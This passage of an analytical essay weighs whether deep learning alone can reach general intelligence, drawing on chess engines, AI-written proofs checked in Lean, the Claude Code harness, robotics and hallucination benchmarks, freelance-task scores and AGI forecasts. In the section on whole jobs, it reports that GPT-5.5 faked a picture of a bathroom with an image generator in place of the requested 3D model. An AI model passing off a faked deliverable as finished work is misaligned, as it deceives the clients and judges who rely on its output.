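| Stockfish 16 (1.5 seconds per move) | – | 2935 |

At these ratings, the transformer would score about 2.5% of the possible points against Stockfish. Search added 440 rating points to Leela and 478 to AlphaZero. Making the transformer 30 times larger, from 9 million to 270 million weights, added 274. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether further scaling would close the gap.

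The transformer also relies heavily on search done before the games. Stockfish rated all the training moves, which took the equivalent of about 24 years on one processor. The transformer sometimes failed to win from a winning position, so the program consulted Stockfish when the five best moves all seemed at least 99% certain to win.

A network can play chess extremely well without search, but in later results the best programs still use it. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that one recent chess network gained about 310 rating points from its own search, although each move took 30 times as long. Stockfish and Leela, which both search, had ratings of 3652 and 3444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), but those ratings come from a different list and cannot be compared with the ones in the table. Chess is an ideal case for search because the rules are exact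 and a computer can simulate moves with very little computation.

### From AlphaGeometry to ordinary language

Mathematics went further in the other direction. In January 2024, Trinh and colleagues described AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. It works on a problem in a loop:

1. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the given facts until it reaches the goal or runs out of new conclusions.
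2. If it runs out, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as a new point.
3. The engine starts again with the larger diagram.

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The engine may have no rule that applies directly. If the language model adds the midpoint of the third side and connects it to the opposite corner, the new line splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, and the engine can deduce that their angles match.

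In this system, the symbolic engine did much of the reasoning itself. It solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. It also generated all of the language model's training data, about 100 million artificial theorems with proofs.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, used the proof assistant Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean. A network then suggested proof steps, a tree search explored them, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. Whenever the system completed a proof, training made the network more likely to suggest the steps that had worked. For a hard contest problem, the system also generated many variations and trained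 on those.

AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

A year later, OpenAI reached the gold medal standard with 35 points, using a general-purpose reasoning model. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the model had no access to Lean, code, the internet or any other tools, and had about as long to think as the students. Google DeepMind got the same score with a version of Gemini that also wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The seven extra points don't measure the effect of removing Lean, because the problems were different from those of 2024 and the models were a year newer. But the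 results do show that a network could reach this level without a proof checker while it worked, with people grading its answers afterward.

### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker can help a system find a proof, provide rewards for training the system, or give people confidence in the result. AlphaProof used Lean for all three. OpenAI's 2026 results show less need for a proof checker in finding proofs.

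In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In an email that Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the real technical news was how little scaffolding the model needed compared with earlier tools. He still expected future work to combine smaller models with more scaffolding. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten more results. The model found the arguments before formalizing them in Lean.

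OpenAI then gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on October 6 published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the manuscripts from a single prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most followed one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, too little to pay for a swarm of 10,000 agents.

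This is strong evidence that a model can do original mathematics without a purpose-built system like AlphaProof. But the network may not have worked entirely alone, since a single agent can still run code, and OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results. The hardest problems may also need more organization, or at least far more computation. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

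Lean may have contributed more to the model's training. Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics* describes a line of research in which models attempt formal proofs, get feedback from a checker and repair their mistakes. A model trained this way could later write good proofs in ordinary language, much as DeepMind's chess transformer plays without the search that produced its training data. OpenAI has published too little about the model's training for outsiders to judge how much Lean contributed.

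The proof checker's clearest contribution in 2026 was certainty that results were correct. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no one can personally check every result they rely on. Hundreds of new papers in one day make this problem much worse. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the October results, and the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, later put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45%. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

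A certificate guarantees only the statement as written in Lean, which can differ slightly from the intended one. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. The Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen and his colleagues found such a mismatch for Navier–Stokes. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

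OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is a similar case. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company as saying that its models had a proof in ordinary language on September 9 and that it finished the version for the proof checker Lean on October 16, more than five weeks after the discovery. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but people have to decide whether it answers the question they care about.

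### How a coding agent works

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code relies on its harness constantly. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a failing test. Ozaki, in *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent*, follows an example like this through the program:

1. The harness collects the request, the project's instructions and the conversation so far, and shortens them if they are too long.
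2. The model replies with a request to run the test.
3. The harness checks whether it has permission to run that command.
4. It runs the test and adds the error message to the conversation.
5. The model reads the error and asks to open or edit a file, and the cycle repeats.

The loop normally ends when the model produces a reply that contains no further action. Unlike AlphaGo's search, the loop does not compare many possible sequences of actions or go back to try another branch. The model's output determines the next action, and the harness either carries it out or blocks it.

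### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, which has more than 500,000 lines. In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved him right. He pointed to a 3,167-line block in the file print.ts, with 486 branch points and if-then conditions nested 12 levels deep, and called it classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

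Many people have cited an estimate, reported in *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), that 98.4% of Claude Code's code surrounds a simple loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats. Most of the surrounding code manages permissions, shortens long conversations, stores sessions, connects extensions and delegates work to other agents. The researchers did not carefully measure this figure themselves. Greyling, in *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, attributes it to "one community estimate", and Ozaki notes that the study puts it in a low tier of evidence.

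The percentage is very weak evidence about what makes Claude Code capable, because it counts lines of the harness and leaves out the neural network. The remaining 1.6%, about 8,000 lines, is code that deals with the model's decisions, not the model itself. Ozaki also observes that the harness would fail with a much weaker model.

Marcus's choice of file is questionable too. He describes print.ts as the kernel at the centre of the program, but Ozaki locates the loop shared by all versions of Claude Code in a different file, query.ts.

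Others reply that all this is just software engineering. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic use that term and discuss harnesses openly, which weakens Marcus's complaint that companies are hiding their use of symbolic methods. Marcus told an interviewer that symbolic AI "is, in reality, computer programming". By that definition, Claude Code is neurosymbolic, but so is almost any network built into a product, because ordinary code has to load it and pass it data.

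A more useful distinction is whether the code contains knowledge of how to do the task. AlphaGeometry's engine contains rules of geometry and derives conclusions from them, while Claude Code's harness has no comparable rules for repairing a program. According to Infobae, old expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge in rules, whereas the model now supplies that knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. So Claude Code supports Marcus's claim that networks work better with conventional software around them, but gives much less support to his view that designers should build in knowledge and reasoning.

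### Deleting the scaffolding

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, thinks much of the harness is temporary. In *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, ayushjj reports Cherny's view that extra engineering may improve performance by 10–20% in some area, but that the next model often makes it unnecessary. Cherny's team has a framed copy of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* on the wall. In an interview published by Versolexis, Cherny said that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

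According to The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's standing instructions when Claude Opus 5 came out, because many of them corrected mistakes the new model no longer made. This is good evidence that better training can replace some instructions. But those instructions were English text, so deleting them does not show that symbolic code is disappearing.

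Some of the code seems likely to stay. According to Infobae, Cherny said in July that nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, was security, permissions and automatic checks. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared versions of eight harnesses three months apart and found that rules about behaviour were moving from written prompts into configuration settings, which software can enforce. They also found harnesses growing into platforms with plugins, marketplaces and controls for companies. Users may want more control over what models do even as the models need less help with reasoning.

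### When 93% is not enough

A hard rule can still be useful, as OpenAI's work on output formats shows. Software that uses a language model often needs answers laid out in fixed fields. In August 2024, according to Infobae, OpenAI's model followed the required format 93% of the time in the company's test with training alone. Adding a constraint in ordinary code raised this to 100%.

The constraint applies as the model writes, so the model cannot break the format, however unusual the request. Before each token, a program determines which tokens the format allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the next item must be a number, and the model gives "4" a probability of 60%, "7" 20% and "forty" 20%, the program removes "forty" and rescales "4" to 75% and "7" to 25%.

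At a 7% failure rate, 70,000 of every million answers would be malformed, so the difference matters a great deal to a business. But the constraint guarantees only the form of the answer, so the model may still choose 4 as the first digit when the right number starts with 7.

Better training could reduce the 7%, perhaps to almost nothing, but a very low error rate still isn't a guarantee. Infobae gives the example of an assistant that must never refund more than $500. A model may fail to follow that instruction in its prompt, but it cannot get around a limit in the program that makes the payment. This is the best argument for keeping symbolic software around a network, because it applies even if the network reasons well.

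### Helpful, necessary or built in

The debate about Claude Code combines three claims: that tools help, that they are necessary, and that designers must supply them. Few people seriously dispute the first. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that automatically revises a coding agent's harness using feedback from earlier attempts. The system reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems from GitHub. When the researchers examined the parts separately, the improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the software connecting them, but not from the written instructions alone.

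Whether a system needs tools depends on the task and the standard its work must meet. A coding agent needs some way to run commands to test its work, but it may not need much else. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a command line, yet its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of harnesses about a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models and dates, so they do not prove that the extra code is useless. Much of that code is there for safety, cost and recovery from errors, which the test does not measure. A model can find a mathematical proof without Lean, but someone who wants near certainty that a very long proof is correct has good reason to check it in Lean.

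The claim that designers must supply the tools has the least support. Lin and colleagues' system started with only a command line and developed its own tools and memory, and the resulting harness also worked with other families of models. Models write much of the software for commercial harnesses too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that, by June 2026, Cherny had not written any code by hand for eight months. However, people still directed the work and decided what to keep.

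Designers still have to provide a computer that can run the model's programs, and they have a separate reason to control its permissions. A model could write a good spending limit for itself, but the limit wouldn't protect anyone if the model could also change it at any time.

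## What AI systems still lack, and whether it needs a new method

A harness can store a model's notes and run its code, but it cannot make up for everything the network does badly. Leading systems still learn less efficiently than people, handle objects clumsily and often guess when they do not know an answer. Ordinary deep learning is closing some of these gaps quickly, but there is a serious argument that it will not be enough to close others.

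### Learning on the job

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Unlike an employee, who will usually avoid repeating a mistake the next day, the model can repeat one indefinitely unless its input includes a warning about it.

Developers could keep training the model as it works, but training on new material tends to damage what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a neuron with two inputs and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 1). It is then trained to output 0 for (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, gradient descent changes only the first weight, which falls to 0. This corrects the output for (1, 0) but lowers the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone doesn't raise the second weight.

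One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In this case, training on both leads to weights of 0 and 1. Louis Béthune and colleagues found in 2025 that replay prevented forgetting in language models even when old data made up only 1% of the mixture used for further training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) studies replay in which the model generates the old examples itself.

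Another remedy allows only weight changes that preserve old answers. Lowering the first weight by 0.5 while raising the second by 0.5 keeps the answer for (1, 1) at 1. AlphaEdit, a method that *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites, uses this principle to edit facts in language models. But two weights cannot store a third unrelated fact, and even a large network could run out of harmless changes after years of updates. Size alone does not seem to prevent forgetting. When Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more, perhaps because they had more knowledge to lose.

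In practice, developers mostly rely on notes and long inputs. Coding agents used to summarize their work whenever the input filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer arrangement in which the model keeps separate notes and can search its earlier messages.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes are enough. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Some skills are very hard to put into words. But Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that longer inputs might cover much of what people learn at work. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes a person around 50 hours to read.

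In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) argues for a different method, using networks whose connections are either on or off and which store each memory as a small set of active neurons. If each memory uses 20 neurons out of 2,000, two random memories will share only 0.2 neurons on average, so storing a new one hardly disturbs the old ones. This directly addresses forgetting, but Overmann has built only small models and has not yet achieved even basic language ability. The memory module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, by contrast, would stay within deep learning.

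A long trial at a real company could help decide between these views. One copy of a model would keep notes, and another would also train on its experience. If the first kept pace with new human employees for a year, notes would be enough. If only the second kept pace, and it retained its old skills, deep learning would need a better training procedure. If both stopped improving, the case for something like Overmann's design would be much stronger.

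### Learning from less

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so most have heard fewer than 100 million by their teens. DeepSeek's 2026 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times as many.

The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), its two main tracks limit text to 10 million and 100 million words, and the contest emphasizes grammar. A typical test checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "The keys to the house are lost" than to "The keys to the house is lost". *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

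In 2023 the winning models beat models trained on trillions of words, according to the organizers' report. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Attempts to train models on easier text first mostly failed in the first contest.

So a neural network can learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The contest provides much less evidence about reasoning or knowledge of the world, where larger models do far better. Its results give some support to both sides. In 2024, entries that used more computation on the same small amount of text tended to score higher, as Sutton would expect. But *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, a model's built-in biases largely determine what it learns. Convolution likewise helped image networks most when data was scarce.

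Amodei has argued that the comparison with a child is unfair, because pretraining does part of the work that evolution did for people. But the size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit in 0.75 gigabytes, while DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion weights would take 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar point in 2019 and concluded that the genome must encode rules for wiring a brain rather than the finished wiring. How quickly children learn is therefore good evidence that a much more efficient learner is possible, but it doesn't show whether that learner would resemble today's networks.

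Developers can ignore the gap where data is plentiful, since they train a model once and then copy it, but not where data is scarce, as with a rare language or a new machine. The most informative experiment would train a network on roughly what one child sees, hears and reads, then give it a textbook on an unfamiliar subject. If better training objectives alone let the network learn the subject as a teenager would, closing the gap would not require a new method. If only networks with built-in concepts of objects and causes succeeded, the result would favor Lake and Tenenbaum's view.

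### Physical skill

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, and billions more in simulation, by the time it opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020. The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move, but LeCun would reply that this supports his argument, because she learned a world model in those years.

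General-purpose language models have recently become much better at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. The scores below also give credit for partly finished tasks:

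| Model family | Previous version | Version released in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 46.1 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT Sol | 33.1 | 53.7 |

The main problem was using the robot's hands. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher attempts they put only five dishes in the rack. Every model that moved a box onto a shelf did it by squeezing the box between the robot's palms.

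Longer jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, which tests complete jobs such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of 16 jobs when it controlled free-floating grippers, but none of the nine models tested finished a job with a realistic robot body. On short, separate tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 46 out of 80 (57.5%). If each step succeeded at that rate, a five-step job would succeed only about 6% of the time, so accumulating errors may explain much of the failure.

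Specialized networks still have an advantage in movement. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of the specialized models at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until its instructions mentioned the handles. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

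Roboticists disagree about whether this division will last. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replies that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too big to run on board a robot. Some of the delay comes from the control software. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. New control tools raised its success from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model.

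More data has also solved problems that seemed to need something new. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for these robots says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, by training on more demonstrations.

Robots in factories have so far done much narrower work. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, but that was one repetitive task. Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots are still scripted or remotely controlled.

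This dispute is mostly within deep learning, because specialized controllers and LeCun's world models are also neural networks. The amount of practice a system needs matters more than its final score. If a general model could learn an unfamiliar manual job in a few hours, without a separate controller that had trained for thousands of hours, LeCun's objection would be much weaker.

### Knowing when not to answer

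AA-Omniscience is a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The test also has an overall index, correct answers minus wrong ones, which here is 36. A model that answered only 45 correctly, got two wrong and declined 53 would have a rate of about 4% and a better index, 43.

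Real models differ about as much as these two. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. In March, a rate of 22% was a record low, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

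The overall index has improved too. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 44. A tiny model had the lowest hallucination rate on that list, 1%, so declining to answer is a separate skill from knowing the answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, blames language models' guessing on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure then gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and the model would do better to decline. Supporters of probabilistic programs can argue that a system should calculate its uncertainty explicitly, but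 the scoring is a simpler explanation for much of the guessing.

The network may already contain the information it needs to judge when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. Together with the large differences between similar models, this suggests that developers can reduce guessing by changing what they reward. If models that had learned not to guess on factual questions still guessed in long projects or unfamiliar fields, that would strengthen the case for a separate mechanism to track uncertainty.

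### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can do a complete freelance project. It covers 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The later scores come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

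| Model | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The top score has doubled about every three months, though it cannot keep doing so for much longer. Part of the increase came from the harness, which the Center for AI Safety improved in 2026 by giving agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. The Center also added a second agent that critiques the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

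Human judges are still necessary. An automated judge estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17.9% of projects, but people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D, but it used an image generator to fake a picture of one. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the fake, and the automated judge had trouble operating the software.

Models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. They should have done worse on those projects if they mainly lacked the ability to stay on track. They failed at particular tasks, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast video game, some of which a professional can do quickly. This looks more like a collection of weak skills than a single missing method, and the skills have been improving with each new model.

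Freelance projects also suit today's systems, because each one comes with a written brief and ends when the client gets the files. A permanent employee has to learn a company's habits over months. Patel's objection about learning on the job would therefore still apply to a system that scored near 100%.

### Invention

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument that AI systems lack a kind of reasoning. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction is concluding that the street is wet because rain wets streets and it has rained. Induction is concluding, after many wet mornings, that rain wets streets. Abduction is seeing a wet street and proposing that it rained. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but cannot do the creative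 kind of abduction, which proposes an explanation nobody has thought of.

Zahavy's example is Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory had only one known failure, a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein imagined a person in a closed box accelerating through space. That person would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth, so Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy accepts that an LLM could probably derive the theory from that principle, but he thinks AI needs a world model in which it can run such experiments to find the principle.

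The weakest part of this argument is its claim that physical simulation is necessary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck did not need to imagine sensations in 1900 to propose that energy comes in units proportional to frequency. They suggest that the missing ingredient is real consequences for being wrong, which a model with fixed weights does not have. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) identifies four routes to new mathematical ideas, which makes it less likely that only one mechanism is missing.

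Zahavy also says the ARC puzzles already test part of abduction, namely inferring a hidden rule from a few examples. Leading models have since largely solved the version he had in mind.

The AI-made proofs of 2026 are a harder test of his claim. The Erdős problem that OpenAI's model resolved in May concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. For 80 years the best known arrangement was a suitably scaled square grid, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better. The model had to show that much better arrangements exist, so following the established thinking would have misled it. This is strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only recombine what is already known.

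It doesn't refute Zahavy's narrower claim. He tailored his proposal to physics and noted that a mathematician usually has a definite conjecture to settle, while Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity needed a new theory. In mathematics the axioms were fixed and the model could check its work by logic alone. Choosing a fruitful question, or a new physical principle with almost no data to support it, may be a different skill.

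*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model gives the standard answer when that answer is provably ruled out, and ARC-AGI-4 will also try to test new ideas. Hassabis has suggested a more direct experiment, training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at Einstein's theory. Success would prove Zahavy wrong, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911, and the model might have had too little to learn from.

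## How the answer changes forecasts, research and safety plans

The likely arrival date of general intelligence depends heavily on whether invention, lasting memory and dexterity are separate problems or whether one advance would solve them all.

### Why the number of missing advances matters

Suppose AGI needs just one more advance, and the chance that it is still missing halves every ten years. Researchers then have an even chance of making it within a decade. If AGI needs several such advances, and progress on one doesn't help with the others, the slowest sets the date:

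| Missing advances | Chance of having them all within ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 5 | 3% | 30 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 39 |

These figures assume that the advances are independent and that research continues at the same pace. But a single improvement, such as a learner that needs far less data, might supply several of the missing abilities at once. AI might also speed up research. If it made all research five times as fast from the end of the fifth year, the first ten years would contain 30 years of work at the old pace. Each advance would then have an 87.5% chance of arriving within those ten years. The chance of all five arriving would be 51%, about the same as for a single advance without AI's help.

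However, the speed-up has to apply to every missing advance. If one of the five needed a human insight that AI could not speed up, the chance would fall to 29%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a strong form of this doubt about scaling, in which today's systems are not generally intelligent and cannot invent the methods that would make them so. The AI-made proofs of 2026 make this harder to believe, but it could still be true of inventions that no proof checker or program test can confirm.

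Marcus gave another reason to expect delay in his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Even after someone invents the missing tools, engineers have to get them out of the laboratory and make them work together, and nobody had fully integrated such a collection before. He thought seven years might well be too short. This work would make the dates in the table later, although it is probably quicker now that models write so much software.

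### What researchers said

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, of whom 67% were mainly in academia and about 20% were students. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it.

The question did not define "current AI approaches", so someone who expects neural networks to need a better memory could have given the same answer as someone who wants to add a logic engine. The result is good evidence that few of these researchers expected scale alone to be enough, but it doesn't show how many thought AGI would need something other than deep learning.

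Another question, closer to the dispute, was about "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more, while 38.2% said 25% or less. But only slightly more than 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear what half of a system would mean; measured by lines of code, Claude Code might already be at least half symbolic.

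Sarma and colleagues cite a survey published in October 2025 with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but the researchers collected the answers in 2023, before language models had reached the gold medal standard in mathematics without tools. In the same survey, the median date for full automation of labor was 2116. The two milestones sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

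### What forecasters expect

Sarma and colleagues, who wrote their April 2026 review for the RAND Corporation with language models doing most of the drafting, call the sufficiency of scaling arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They match views about methods with dates and policies:

| View | Expected arrival of AGI | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current designs are enough, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid change |
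| Deep learning needs some new architectures | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Focus on governing narrow AI, avoid overpreparing and fund diverse approaches |

They treat economic skeptics as a separate group. These skeptics may expect very capable AI soon, but they think regulation, robotics and slow-moving organizations will delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

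People can hold one of the table's views about methods without accepting the date beside it. LeCun wants new architectures, yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. Someone who thinks many methods are missing can also expect an early date if they expect AI to do the research needed to find them.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rely heavily on AI doing the research. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than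 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

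The forecast has moved a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had already moved his median date for an earlier milestone, automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The November jump depends largely on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Simpler extrapolations also gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but some used Anthropic's figures or people's reports of their own productivity.

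Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives another reason for caution. METR's best-known tests use clearly specified software tasks, but coding is a shrinking part of what AI researchers do, and AI progress on the messier parts of research could lag by years. When a model has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, it typically always succeeds on a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group, so a company that dismissed all its researchers would be left with tasks its models could not complete.

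### How earlier predictions turned out

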